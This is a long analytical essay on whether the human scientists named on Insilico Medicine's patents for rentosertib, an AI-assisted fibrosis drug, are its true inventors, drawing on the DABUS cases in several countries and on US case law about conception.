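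The published sources do not settle this. Rentosertib is unlikely to have come straight out of the first run, because Ren and colleagues place it after the failures of the early compounds. A chemist may have taken one of those compounds and drawn a better version, or the scientists may have put the new requirements into Chemistry42 and picked rentosertib from its output, much as they did with CDK20. Insilico built the software with such work in mind. *From Paper to Industrial-scale Platform*, a post about its development, describes how users can add project-specific predictive models for lead optimisation.

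The paper's wording supports both possibilities. In the abstract, the scientists write that they generated rentosertib "using AI-driven methodology", and in the introduction, that the platform "assisted in developing" the drug. In the discussion, they write that they used Chemistry42 to discover the "lead" compounds, which could mean rentosertib or the compounds that came before it.

Stepan and Meanwell, two chemists outside Insilico, read the paper as describing a two-step process. In their one-page summary of it, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify TRAF2- and NCK-Interacting Kinase* (2024), they write that the scientists used Chemistry42 to identify "precursors" of rentosertib and then optimised them. This is the most natural reading, but it is based on the paper, not on independent knowledge of the project. Stepan and Meanwell also write that rentosertib "resulted from the application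 of Chemistry42", and they do not say whether the optimisation was done by hand.

The statement of author contributions at the end of the paper does not credit anyone with designing the molecule either. It credits Zhavoronkov and Feng Ren with conceiving the study, and Aliper, Aladinskiy, Kukharenko and others with contributing intellectually to the design of the assays (laboratory tests). Such statements follow a journal's conventions, so the omission does not prove that no person designed the molecule, but the named inventors would need better evidence to show that they did.

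Insilico's general counsel, Wang (2025), gives another account in *Navigating the USPTO’s AI inventorship guidance in AI-driven drug discovery*. Wang writes that the output for this project "was not a single compound, but rather a diverse set of candidate molecules", and that choosing among them for synthesis and testing took "significant human expertise". According to Wang, chemists, biologists and data scientists typically agree on the pharmacophore together. Users of such software may adjust the settings and rerun it several times, and they do not simply take the highest-scoring structure. Wang adds that AI platforms cannot yet produce an exact compound that is both effective and low in toxicity "without human intervention".

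Wang has an obvious interest in this account, because the company's most valuable patents depend on its scientists having contributed enough. The article is also a commentary on US Patent Office guidance that called for significant human contributions. But the account's main points agree with the paper by the scientists, who had the opposite incentive. Chemistry42 also produced varied output for CDK20, and people then selected from it.

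Even so, the account helps the inventors less than it may seem to, because if the scientists selected rentosertib from a set of candidates, its structure was already in the set. Wang writes that the chosen compounds need further modification, but this is about AI drug discovery in general, and Wang does not report that a chemist drew rentosertib. That detail would have been very useful to include, so its absence is some evidence that the software produced the final structure. The evidence is weak because there could be good reasons for leaving the detail out, such as saving it for a court.

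Parts of the article could help a challenger. Wang writes that users of finished AI tools "can simply insert target or compound information", set their criteria and generate results. Wang also argues that the people who build AI models deserve more recognition, citing industry experts' view that these systems "create and invent".

Insilico gives the software more of the credit in its publicity. The drug's page on the company's website has the heading "Novel structure generated by AI" and attributes the structure to Chemistry42. In July 2026 the company was more careful, describing an "AI-identified target" but an "AI-empowered molecule", a term that could cover almost any division of labour between the software and the scientists (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

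The scientific paper doesn't fully support the website's heading, but the sources don't support the claim that chemists designed rentosertib by hand either. The company's internal records would settle the matter, especially the output of each Chemistry42 run and the chemists' notes from the optimisation stage. If rentosertib's structure appears in the software's output before it appears in anyone's notes, the inventors will have to rely on the requirements they set and the selection they made. If a chemist drew it first, their position is much stronger. Wang writes that Insilico keeps detailed logs of its staff's contributions, but doesn't say whether it did so when it was developing rentosertib.

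### How long it took, and when it began

Ren and colleagues put the time from discovering the target to nominating a preclinical candidate at roughly 18 months. A preclinical candidate is the compound a company chooses for the safety studies required before human testing, so the 18 months did not include clinical trials. The first volunteer in the Phase 1 trial in New Zealand took the drug on 21 February 2022, and Phase 2 came later.

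Another figure that often appears in articles about Insilico, 46 days, comes from the company's earlier work on DDR1, a different kinase. In 2018 a single generative model called GENTRL produced structures that could block DDR1. The scientists filtered them, picked 40 of those left at random, and chose six to synthesize based on how hard they would be to make. By day 35 they had made and tested all six, and two worked at very low concentrations. Wang mistakenly attributes the 46 days to the lung drug. The mistake is understandable because DDR1 also plays a part in fibrosis, but it is a reason to check the article's other details.

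The 18 months are harder to fit with the patents. Insilico first filed on TNIK inhibitors in February 2019, and the scientists' paper does not give a start or end date for the 18 months. If PandaOmics had already picked TNIK by the time of that filing, Insilico must have nominated its candidate by about August 2020, some six months before it first filed on the family that includes rentosertib, in February 2021. This is possible, but if the nomination came close to the 2021 filing, the 18 months began around August 2019. Insilico would then have been working on TNIK inhibitors before its software picked TNIK as a target.

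Some evidence supports the later start. The public archive that supplied the 15 datasets numbers them roughly in the order they arrive, and the highest number, GSE150910, suggests that the dataset arrived in 2020. The ranking in the paper therefore seems to be more recent than the first patent filing, although Insilico may have run an earlier version with fewer datasets. One innocent explanation is that the company first took up TNIK as a cancer target, which is how the 2020 application mostly presents it, and that PandaOmics later connected it with lung scarring. In that case, the program would still have contributed something new, but the project would have built on earlier work on TNIK.

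The dates do not show who or what first chose TNIK, or exactly which compounds Insilico had in February 2019. The published text is that of the full application, filed a year later, and applicants can add material in between. Software could have designed the early compounds even though Insilico launched Chemistry42 only in 2020, because the company already had other generative software, including GENTRL.

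The timing matters most for the older patents. Ren and colleagues describe the development of rentosertib and cite the newer patent family. The compounds in the 2019 family may have come from different software and perhaps from different people's choices. Neither a challenger nor Insilico could assume that the paper describes how anyone arrived at the broad group of compounds in the '160 patent.

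### Who or what did each step

| Step | Software | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the search for a target | Supplied data and scoring methods | Chose fibrosis, supplied 15 datasets, restricted the search to new, druggable kinases |
| Choosing TNIK | Ranked it first of five top candidates | Decided to pursue it |
| Setting requirements for the molecule | Provided tools and default settings | Chose the ATP pocket and the two-point pharmacophore; unclear who set the other limits |
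| Generating structures | Ran 30 generative models in parallel | No reported part in drawing the first structures |
| Scoring and filtering | Removed unsuitable structures, scored the rest and fed the scores back to the models | May have adjusted the settings and run the software again |
| Selecting compounds to make | Scored and ranked the candidates | Made the selection; the company made and tested fewer than 80 compounds |
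| Finding faults in the early compounds | Had predicted drug-like properties, not always correctly | Found rapid breakdown, poor solubility and a risk of drug interactions through laboratory tests |
| Arriving at rentosertib's exact structure | Unclear: may have generated it or only its precursors | Set the aims of the optimisation; unclear whether a chemist drew the structure |
| Choosing rentosertib as the drug candidate | No reported part | Compared test results and nominated it |

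## Why only a human can be named as inventor

Stephen Thaler, an American technologist, brought the leading US case on whether a machine can be an inventor. He said that his AI system, DABUS, and no human, had come up with a drinks container and a flashing light. He applied for patents on them in many countries, naming DABUS as the sole inventor, and went to court when patent offices rejected the applications.

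DABUS stands for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience". Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022) describes it as "connectionist" AI, meaning software made of artificial neural networks. The container's shape is based on fractal geometry, in which similar patterns repeat at smaller and smaller scales. The light, called the "Neural Flame" in the US application, flashes in a new way to attract attention. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Supreme Court rules that AI system cannot be named as inventor* mentions that it could be used in emergencies.

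Thaler filed in Britain in late 2018 and in the United States in July 2019. Ryan Abbott, a University of Surrey professor and practising lawyer, organised the campaign and argued the US appeal. The campaign was a series of separate test cases, each under a different law, though The Japan Times (2024) called it a "transnational class action lawsuit".

### Why Thaler did not name himself

Thaler developed, owned and ran DABUS, so he could have named himself as the inventor, probably without objection, because patent offices rarely ask how an inventor had an idea. Instead, he told the US Patent Office that he had not contributed to the conception of either invention. He added that anyone with ordinary skill in the field could have put the ideas in DABUS's output into practice, which ruled out other people as inventors too. In the space for the inventor's last name on the forms, he wrote that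 artificial intelligence had generated the invention.

US law requires inventors to swear an oath or sign a declaration, so Thaler signed one on DABUS's behalf. He also needed a right to the patents, so he filed a document assigning himself all of DABUS's rights as an inventor.

Thaler said he had no part in the inventions, and the patent offices of the US, Britain and Japan did not dispute his account. The courts in those countries therefore considered the legal question of what would follow if a machine had invented something by itself, and did not investigate whether DABUS had. Articles about the case often say DABUS invented the container "autonomously", which is Thaler's description and not a court's finding.

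### The reasoning in *Thaler v. Vidal*

The Patent Office treated the two applications as incomplete because they had no valid inventor, and a federal district court in Virginia agreed. Thaler then appealed to the Federal Circuit, the court that hears patent appeals from the whole country. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), decided on 5 August, Judge Leonard Stark wrote for a unanimous panel of three that the law allows only human inventors. (Katherine Vidal was the director of the Patent Office.)

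Stark began with the wording of the statute and declined to discuss the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems. Section 100(f), which dates from 2011, defines an inventor as an "individual". Congress used the same word in defining a joint inventor and in the section on the inventor's oath.

The statute does not define "individual", so Stark turned to its ordinary meaning. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), a case about a different statute, the Supreme Court had held that the noun ordinarily means a human being. Dictionaries define it the same way. The Dictionary Act, a federal law on how to read other federal laws, also supports this reading. It defines "person" to include companies and other organisations "as well as individuals", and if Congress lists individuals separately from companies, it presumably means humans.

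*Mohamad* also established that "individual" in a statute means a human unless there is some indication that Congress intended otherwise, so Thaler had to find such an indication in the patent statute. Stark found only signs that Congress meant a human. The section on the oath has the inventor state a belief about "himself or herself", and Congress did not add "itself". The panel did not decide whether an AI system can form beliefs, but it noted that nothing in the record showed that one can, and that Thaler had signed the statements himself.

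Finally, Stark cited two decisions, from 1993 and 2013, in which the Federal Circuit had said that inventors must be natural persons. Those cases were about companies and states, but Stark said the court's reasoning had not depended on their being groups of people. The panel ended its analysis there because it had found the text unambiguous.

Some of these steps are weaker than others. Congress probably wrote "himself or herself" without thinking about software, and *Mohamad* was about whether people could sue an organisation. But Thaler still loses under the default rule, because if Congress never thought about AI, it gave no indication that "individual" includes AI.

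Thaler had two other arguments from the text:

- Section 101 begins "Whoever invents or discovers", and "whoever" can include non-humans. The panel answered that the same section makes patents subject to the statute's other requirements, including the definition of an inventor. A company can infringe a patent, but this doesn't make it capable of inventing.
- Under section 103, the manner in which someone made an invention does not prevent it from being patentable, and Thaler argued that excluding AI inventors would break this rule. The panel answered that section 103 is about whether an invention is obvious, and does not override a definition of who can be an inventor.

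The second answer could be useful to drug companies. Section 103 still doesn't rule out a patent on a molecule merely because somebody found it through routine testing, or perhaps by running a program, but the company also needs a human inventor.

### Abbott's case for recognising AI inventors

Abbott argues mainly that patents on AI-generated inventions would encourage people to build the software, run it and pay to develop what it produces. The usual objection is that software does not need encouragement to invent, but Abbott's argument is about the people who make these decisions. A drug company has to pay for the same clinical trials whether a chemist or a program designed the molecule. On Thaler's behalf, Abbott also argued that patents would encourage owners to disclose AI-generated inventions to the public.

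The Federal Circuit called these policy arguments speculative and said they had no basis in the statute or the record. It also rejected an argument from the Constitution, which empowers Congress to grant patents "to promote the progress of science and the useful arts". Thaler argued that refusing AI inventors would hinder such progress and might therefore be unconstitutional, so the court should read the statute in a way that avoided the problem. The panel replied that the clause gives Congress a power, which Congress used by passing the patent statute. Thaler had not argued, and in the panel's view could not argue, that limiting inventorship to humans is unconstitutional. Courts also choose a reading to avoid a constitutional problem only when the statute is ambiguous.

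These are good answers about what the statute means, but they don't show that the rule is good, and the panel didn't need to decide whether it is.

Abbott's other argument, about honesty, is harder to dismiss. If only humans can be inventors, a company whose software did all the inventing has a strong reason to name a person who invented nothing. Thaler made this argument in the Japanese courts, saying that requiring an inventor's name could lead to more applications with false ones. He added that nobody would be able to challenge the resulting patents, because in Japan only the person whose invention was taken can bring such a challenge. The Intellectual Property High Court (2025) accepted that these points could be regarded as problems with a law that does not account for AI inventions, but left them to the legislature.

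Thaler's experience supports the argument. He lost because he disclosed the machine's role. A less honest applicant with the same facts could have signed the inventor's oath. US law deters this to some extent, since a deliberately false oath is a crime. But inventorship is often a matter of judgment, and people can sincerely overestimate their own contributions.

Still, that doesn't mean a patent should name the machine. If lawmakers want to protect such inventions, they could, for example, let the owner apply without naming an inventor. Naming the machine would also require a new rule about who gets the patent, because software can't own or transfer one.

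### What the court left undecided, and why Insilico's patents comply

The Federal Circuit wrote that it was not deciding whether "inventions made by human beings with the assistance of AI" can be patented, so it did not address how much a person must contribute, or what happens if a person and a program each supply part of an idea. The Patent Office has since taken the ruling to mean that AI is legally a tool, but this reading does not bind the courts. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in April 2023, as World IP Review reported. The ruling therefore stands, though the refusal does not mean that the Supreme Court agrees with its reasoning.

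Insilico's patents comply with the ruling "on their face", in Steptoe's phrase, because they list only humans as inventors. An examiner can check this by reading the names.

The Federal Circuit rejected DABUS as an inventor because it was not an individual, so the court never reached the rest of section 100(f), under which the individual must have "invented or discovered" the subject matter. *Thaler* is therefore almost no help in deciding whether Zhavoronkov, Aliper and the others are the true inventors, and it doesn't show that Insilico's patents are either safe or in danger. The facts are also very different. Thaler swore that no human had conceived his inventions, whereas Insilico's scientists chose the binding site, set requirements for the molecule and selected compounds to make.

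### The same rule in copyright

The *MIT Technology Review* article also raised a parallel debate in copyright. The US Copyright Office refuses to protect AI-generated images and text, which worries the Motion Picture Association, the big film studios' trade body, according to Le Fil IA. Thaler also brought the leading copyright case, over a picture that he said one of his AI systems had made by itself. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, on 2 March 2026. *International perspectives on AI-driven pharmaceutical IP challenges* (Wang, Hao and Chen, 2026) treats that refusal as settling the question for patents as well, but *Perlmutter* was only about copyright. The two fields differ in ways that matter for drugs. A studio can claim copyright in only the parts of a film that people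 made, but a company can't sensibly patent only the part of a molecule that people designed. The Copyright Office also expects applicants to disclose any substantial AI-generated material, while the Patent Office does not. A company can legally be the author of its employees' work, though it can never be an inventor.

### DABUS in other countries

Thaler has lost almost everywhere. Baker McKenzie's *Do AIs dream of being an inventor* lists refusals in Israel, New Zealand, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Taiwan, among others, most commonly because the inventor was not a natural person. The table shows how far the best-known cases have gone.

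| Place | Date | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | July 2021 | Patent granted with DABUS as inventor | The office did not examine the substance |
| European Patent Office | December 2021 | Refused | An inventor must have legal capacity |
| Australia | November 2022 | Refused, after Thaler had won in a lower court | The right to a patent must start with a human |
| United States | April 2023 | Refused | "Individual" means a human |
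| United Kingdom | December 2023 | Refused | An inventor must be a natural person, and owning the machine gives no right to a patent |
| Germany | June 2024 | Thaler named, with a note about DABUS | Only a natural person can be named, but using AI does not rule one out |
| Switzerland | June 2025 | DABUS refused, Thaler accepted as inventor | A person who contributes to the AI's process and recognises the invention can be its inventor |
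| Canada | December 2025 | Refused by the patent office; Thaler has appealed | An inventor must be a natural person |
| Japan | March 2026 | Refused | The right to a patent arises only if a human invents |

South Africa's patent is weak evidence for Thaler's position. The Japan Patent Attorneys Association's *DABUS Case in Japan* (2025) notes that the country registered the patent without examination. South African officials check that the forms are in order and leave other questions to the courts, so nobody there seems to have considered whether a machine can be an inventor. When Thaler cited the patent in the United States, the Federal Circuit replied that South Africa's patent office had not been interpreting the US statute.

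Of the countries where the question was actually argued, Australia came closest to accepting an AI as an inventor. In 2021 a Federal Court judge, Jonathan Beach, ruled that DABUS could be one. He reasoned that "inventor" is an agent noun, like "computer" or "dishwasher", which can refer to a person or a thing. Five judges overturned his ruling in April 2022, holding that under the Australian statute the right to a patent has to originate with a human. The High Court then refused to hear Thaler's appeal, which ended the application, according to Managing IP's *Australia’s top court kills DABUS and landmark AI inventor ruling*. Beach's point about language is fair, but it would not have helped in the United States, where the statute defines an inventor as an individual.

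The British case dealt most fully with who would own a machine's invention. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held, in a judgment by Lord Kitchin, that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a natural person. The Act defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. Anyone else who wants the patent, such as an employer, must claim it through the inventor.

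Thaler argued that he was still entitled to the patents because he owned DABUS. He relied on the doctrine of accession, under which the owner of a cow also owns its calf. Kitchin rejected this because an invention is not a physical thing that passes to the owner of the machine that produced it. By the same reasoning, Insilico could not claim a molecule in Britain merely because it owns Chemistry42. It would need to acquire the right from a human inventor.

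But the British court did not stop a person from claiming to be the inventor after using AI as a "highly sophisticated tool", as JD Supra's *UK Supreme Court Rules Against AI Inventorship of Patents* points out. Thaler had never claimed this, and Kitchin thought the patent office was right to take him at his word. IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023) contrasts this with the approach of Australia's High Court. Kitchin also stressed that the appeal was not about whether the law should change, according to NIPC Law's *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS* (2023).

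Canada and Japan have since reached similar conclusions. Canada's Patent Appeal Board refused Thaler's application in June 2025, after saying in a preliminary opinion that AI cannot hold or assign rights (Mondaq, *Canadian Patent Appeal Board says AI cannot be an inventor*). Thaler has asked the Federal Court of Canada to overturn the decision (GreyB, *Thaler Challenges Refusal to Recognize AI as an Inventor on a Patent*, 2025).

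In Japan, the Tokyo District Court relied partly on a statute that lists inventions among the products of "creative activities by human beings", according to a summary on the website of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. On appeal, the Intellectual Property High Court found that Japan's Patent Act creates the right to a patent only when a natural person makes an invention, and has no procedure for granting a patent on any other basis. The court also noted that the Act requires the inventor's *shimei*, a human being's full name, whereas for applicants and owners it also allows a *meishō*, the name of an organisation. Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's final appeal on 4 March 2026, and SOFTIC, a Japanese centre for software law, expects any change to come from the legislature.

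China's patent office also requires inventors to be human, according to Wang, Hao and Chen. *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* (Singh, Sareen and Joshi, 2026) reports the same of Indian law. Naming the software as inventor would have failed everywhere Insilico sought protection for the newer rentosertib patent family.

### Germany and Switzerland: the user as inventor

The German and Swiss rulings are the most relevant to Insilico because both courts also considered whether a person who uses AI can be the inventor.

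Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on 11 June 2024 that only natural persons can be inventors, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Germany* (2024) explains. But the court allowed Thaler's fallback request to name himself as the inventor and add that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. It held that an applicant can, and must, name a human even when AI helped to find the invention, and that the added words did not invalidate the designation. A patent can therefore acknowledge the AI and still name a valid inventor, though Insilico's patents include no such acknowledgment.

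It is less clear how much a person must do to count as an inventor in Germany. Wang and colleagues read the ruling as requiring only minimal participation, and contrast it with a stricter American standard. This may go too far, because the judges were deciding what Thaler could write on a form, not whether he had done enough. A rival who challenged such a patent could raise that question more directly.

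The Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled similarly on 26 June 2025. It refused to let Thaler name DABUS as the inventor or leave the inventor's name blank, but accepted his fallback request to be named himself. According to the court's *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), an inventor must contribute to the AI's process and recognise that the result contains an invention. Lenz & Staehelin's *AI cannot be an inventor* gives training the AI and providing its input as examples of a contribution. The Swiss patent office had argued that merely owning the system was not enough to make someone an inventor. Although Thaler had maintained for years that he was not the inventor, the court sent the application back for examination with him named as such.

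Insilico's scientists would probably pass the Swiss test easily, because they set the requirements and chose the compounds. US courts instead ask whether a person conceived the invention, and someone can recognise a good molecule without having thought of it.

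## Conception: who had the idea of the molecule

US courts have defined conception in almost the same words since *Mergenthaler v. Scudder* (1897). The inventor must have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention as people will later use it. The US Patent Office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board repeated the usual test of completeness in its *Decision on Priority* (2026), which concerned a dispute over the gene-editing method CRISPR. Under that test, an idea is complete only if someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research or experimentation.

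Reduction to practice follows conception. Inventors reduce an invention to practice either by making it and showing that it works, or by filing a patent application that describes it fully. They may leave the making and testing to others, who do not become inventors by carrying out someone else's complete idea, however skilled they are.

Conception happens in someone's head, so courts do not rely on the inventor's word alone. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed with the Supreme Court in 1995 in a case about the AIDS drug AZT, cites the rule that inventors need corroborating evidence. The evidence must show that they disclosed a completed idea clearly enough for a skilled person to make the invention. It can be a witnessed notebook page or a draft patent application.

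Many of the cases on conception began as disputes over who invented something first, because until March 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent, not the first to apply. Insilico filed under the newer system, but courts still use the same definition of conception to decide who is an inventor.

### Setting a goal and testing somebody else's idea

A person who only poses a problem is not an inventor. In *Ex parte Smernoff* (1982), the Patent Office's appeal board held that someone who suggests "an idea of a result to be accomplished", but not the means of accomplishing it, is not a joint inventor. The Patent Office's manual for examiners, which BlueIron IP reproduces, still quotes the passage.

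A patent dispute over a prenatal vitamin had the same outcome. Leon Ellenbogen, of the drug company American Cyanamid, had two University of Colorado researchers study how well women absorbed the iron in its prenatal vitamin. They worked out a better formula, and the company patented it, naming Ellenbogen as the inventor. After years of litigation, the courts held that the researchers were the true inventors and that Ellenbogen had conceived none of it.

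Insilico's decision to look for a fibrosis drug was likewise only a goal. Choosing TNIK as the target narrowed the problem a great deal and might count towards a claim to treating fibrosis by blocking TNIK, but it did not supply a compound. The examiners' manual also quotes a Federal Circuit decision about chemical relatives of the cancer drug Taxol. The court held that general knowledge of how a group of complex compounds should behave does not make someone an inventor of specific compounds in that group.

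Confirming that an idea works is not conception either. The leading case is the Federal Circuit's *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), about AZT, a compound first made in the 1960s. In October 1984 Janet Rideout, a scientist at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome, selected AZT and several other compounds for tests against two mouse viruses of the same type as HIV. AZT did well, but the company could not test it against HIV. On 4 February 1985 it sent a sample, labelled only "Compound S", to Samuel Broder at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. By 6 February the company had drafted a patent application that described treating HIV patients with AZT and gave doses. Broder telephoned on 20 February to report that the compound was active against HIV.

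Two generic manufacturers, Barr and Novopharm, later argued that Broder and a colleague were joint inventors, because nobody at Burroughs Wellcome could reasonably have expected AZT to work before the NIH test. The Federal Circuit disagreed for five of the company's six patents. The draft application showed that the company's scientists already had a definite idea, and inventors do not have to know, or even believe, that their idea will work. The judges accepted that the NIH scientists had been more than "a pair of hands", but concluded that they had confirmed a finished idea. The Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that the Federal Circuit was right, although the NIH had licensed its supposed rights to Barr and stood to earn royalties if Barr won.

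The sixth patent covered using AZT to raise patients' counts of T-cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. The trial judge had treated the rise as an obvious result of giving the drug. The Federal Circuit sent this patent back to the trial court, as the drug-industry newsletter Pink Sheet reported at the time. The Federal Circuit reasoned that conception depends on what the inventors actually had in mind, not on what a skilled person could have thought of. Insilico therefore cannot defend its inventors by showing that a good chemist could have designed rentosertib, because a person must actually have designed it.

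The Federal Circuit again considered inventors' doubts in *Regents of the University of California v. Broad Institute* (2025). Two groups each claimed to have been first to conceive a form of CRISPR that edits DNA in cells with a nucleus, such as those of animals and plants. The University of California relied on a notebook sketch of 1 March 2012 that showed the parts of the system and a "target DNA in mammalian cell". The Broad Institute's scientists had a working system by 5 October. The Board had ruled for the Broad, largely because the Californian scientists had written about their difficulties and doubts. The court held that the Board had confused conception with reduction to practice, and should have asked whether a skilled person could have completed the invention by routine methods. An inventor needs more than a "general hope" of success but does not need to be certain of it.

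The court only sent the question of conception back to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, though some commentators read its ruling as a finding that the Californians had conceived the invention. In March 2026 the Board again decided that they had not proved an earlier conception. It held that they needed to have had in mind any technical features required for the system to work in such cells. An inventor can therefore have a complete idea while doubting that it will work, but identifying the right components may not be enough for conception.

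### Picking one compound out of many

A case about antiperspirants comes closest to what Insilico's scientists did when they chose which structures to make. In 1959 Procter and Gamble wanted to screen compounds that might stop sweating better than one it had already tested. Robert Moffett, an expert at the drug company Upjohn, selected 69 from a list of more than 500. The head of Upjohn's screening office cut these to 60, partly based on how much of each the company had in stock. Francis MacMillan tested them at Procter and Gamble and found one that was outstandingly effective, even at a concentration of 0.01%.

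Both men sought a patent on using such compounds against perspiration. In *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals agreed with the Patent Office that Moffett was the inventor. He did not need to know which of the 69 would succeed. He had chosen each one individually, knew of a way to make it, and had a use for it in mind. MacMillan had run standard tests on another person's suggestions.

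A challenger could compare Chemistry42 to Moffett. Other people set the goal, the software proposed specific structures and scored them for binding and ease of making, and Insilico's scientists picked some to synthesize and test. The comparison is awkward for the company, particularly since nobody in the antiperspirant case suggested that the official who shortened the list was an inventor. But Upjohn already had the compounds in that case and the patent was on a way of using them, so the court did not have to decide who had designed them. Moffett was also a person with an idea that MacMillan could take over, and no court has held that software can have an idea.

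If nobody has settled on a compound before testing, the person who identifies it can be the inventor. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board's *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016) was about growing human stem cells with a ROCK inhibitor, which blocks the enzyme Rho-kinase. Yoshiki Sasai and Kiichi Watanabe, whose application belonged to the Japanese research institute RIKEN, dated their idea to March 2005 and their first success to October. Veit Bergendahl and James Thomson, whose patent belonged to the University of Wisconsin's research foundation, argued that they had thought of the method and made it work on the same day, 16 September 2005. The Board ruled for Bergendahl and Thomson. In its view, no one had a complete idea of the method before that day, so finding the active compound among several was the conception rather than a check on an idea they already had.

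Insilico would rather cite this case than the one about antiperspirants. On this view, the software produced a set of untested candidates, and a person first settled on rentosertib when the laboratory results came in. The comparison is weakened by the fact that Bergendahl and Thomson claimed a method of treating cells, not a new molecule. Identifying the right substance may be enough to invent a new use for it, but a new molecule also has to be designed.

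### The structure and a way to make it

To conceive a new compound, an inventor must have in mind both its structure and a workable method of making it. Asher (2003), in *The Doctrine of Simultaneous Conception and Reduction to Practice*, finds this rule in *Oka v. Youssefyeh*, a Federal Circuit case about an enzyme inhibitor. Drawing a molecule is not enough if neither the inventor nor an ordinarily skilled chemist would know how to make it.

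Working out how to make a compound can be part of its conception. In *Falana v. Kent State University* (2012), Olusegun Falana had joined a project to find additives for liquid crystal displays, devised a way to make a new family of compounds, and used it to make one of them. After Falana left, colleagues used the same method to make a better one, then patented the family without naming Falana as an inventor. The Federal Circuit held that Falana was a joint inventor, but added that devising a method does not always make someone a joint inventor. Falana had also envisioned the structure of the family, and devising the method had taken more than ordinary skill.

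If rentosertib was hard to make, the chemist who worked out how to synthesize it could have a respectable claim to be a joint inventor, even if the software designed the molecule. Sequeira, Yoon and colleagues suggest this defence for small molecules in *Unpacking AI-Assisted Drug Discovery Patents*. In *Emerging Legal Terrain*, an analysis from the law firm Fenwick, Sequeira and Tsang add that companies run a greater risk with antibodies and other proteins, because a laboratory can often send the sequence to a supplier and receive a sample.

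Chemistry42 gives better scores to molecules that chemists can assemble from common building blocks. Synthesizing a molecule that scores well on this measure should therefore take only ordinary skill, which does not count toward inventorship. The '197 patent describes the synthesis of Compound 112 in detail, but that synthesis may still be routine.

### When conception has to wait for an experiment

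The law professor William Robinson wrote in an 1890 treatise that some inventions cannot exist in anyone's mind until an experiment succeeds. A person guesses that a substance will do something, tries it, and has an invention only once it works. Lawyers call this simultaneous conception and reduction to practice.

Asher traces how courts adopted the doctrine. In *Smith v. Bousquet* (1940), the judges held that the inventor of an insecticide had conceived it only when tests showed that it killed mosquito larvae, because nobody could tell from a chemical's structure whether it would harm insects. A later court applied the doctrine to the element americium, whose properties no one could have predicted. In *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991), the Federal Circuit held that scientists had not conceived the gene for erythropoietin, a protein that stimulates red blood cell production, until they had isolated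 it.

Drug research is at least as unpredictable as insecticide research, yet the Federal Circuit refused in the AZT case to make this a general rule for unpredictable fields. The Department of Justice explains that the court treated the older cases as being about evidence. When people work by trial and error and keep changing their minds, a successful experiment may be the best proof that their idea has settled. But uncertainty about whether a drug will work does not by itself delay conception. The USPTO's *2138.04 “Conception”*, a section of the examiners' manual, uses the court's wording to say that the uncertainty must be so great that it "so undermines the specificity of the inventor's idea" that the idea is not yet definite.

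The manual also quotes *MacMillan v. Moffett* for the statement that in some unpredictable areas of chemistry and biology there is no conception before reduction to practice. The quotation is misleading because the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals was describing an argument that MacMillan had borrowed from Robinson, which the court then rejected. It held that the doctrine does not apply to disputes about originality, where the question is who had the idea and who got it from someone else.

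The reason comes from *Applegate v. Scherer* (1964). A chemical company had told a government agency that one of the company's compounds might control sea lampreys, parasitic fish that were damaging fisheries. The agency tested the compound, found that it worked and claimed the invention. The court reasoned that if conception required knowing that the compound worked, the tester would always become the inventor and nobody could safely send an idea out for testing.

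This is a problem for one defence that lawyers have offered for AI-designed drugs. Sequeira and Tsang argue that software outputs only a digital description of a molecule. If the molecule is hard to make, its conception may not be complete until a chemist has isolated it in the laboratory, which would leave room for a human inventor. But a challenge to Insilico's inventors would be about where the idea of the compound came from, which looks more like the dispute in *Applegate* than a race between two laboratories. A court could still distinguish *Applegate*, because with software there is no outside innovator who needs protection from the tester. Even then, this defence would help only if producing rentosertib was unpredictable.

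### The argument against Insilico's named inventors

The strongest case against the inventors targets claim 5 of the '197 patent, which covers only Compound 112, apparently rentosertib. It can be put in four premises:

1. The claim covers one specific chemical structure.
2. To conceive a compound, a person must have its structure in mind.
3. No person had this structure in mind before the software produced it.
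4. Recognising that a structure from software is promising does not amount to conceiving it.

If all of these are true, no human conceived the compound, and nobody named on the patent is an inventor of that claim. A challenger would only have to prove that no person conceived the compound, not that Chemistry42 conceived anything or has anything like a mind.

Nobody can seriously dispute that claim 5 covers a single structure. Insilico's other patents include broader claims, to which the argument applies differently.

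### Can setting the requirements be enough?

Insilico's scientists chose the pocket in TNIK and the two binding features a molecule had to have. The company could argue that its scientists conceived rentosertib by specifying what it had to do, and then used a program to fill in the details.

Cases about DNA give this some support. MG-IP describes a dispute between Sanofi and Pfizer over DNA that encodes part of a receptor, the docking site for a signalling protein. The Federal Circuit held that inventors do not necessarily need the full and correct sequence if they can distinguish the DNA from other materials and define how to obtain it. Insilico might argue that its requirements distinguished the right molecule and that Chemistry42 was the way to obtain it.

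But a vast number of other structures have the same two binding features as rentosertib, so the features don't identify it. Pfizer's scientists had isolated the DNA itself and were wrong only about some of its sequence, whereas Insilico's scientists had neither the molecule nor a drawing of it before the software ran. So on the published account, setting the requirements was not conception of this compound.

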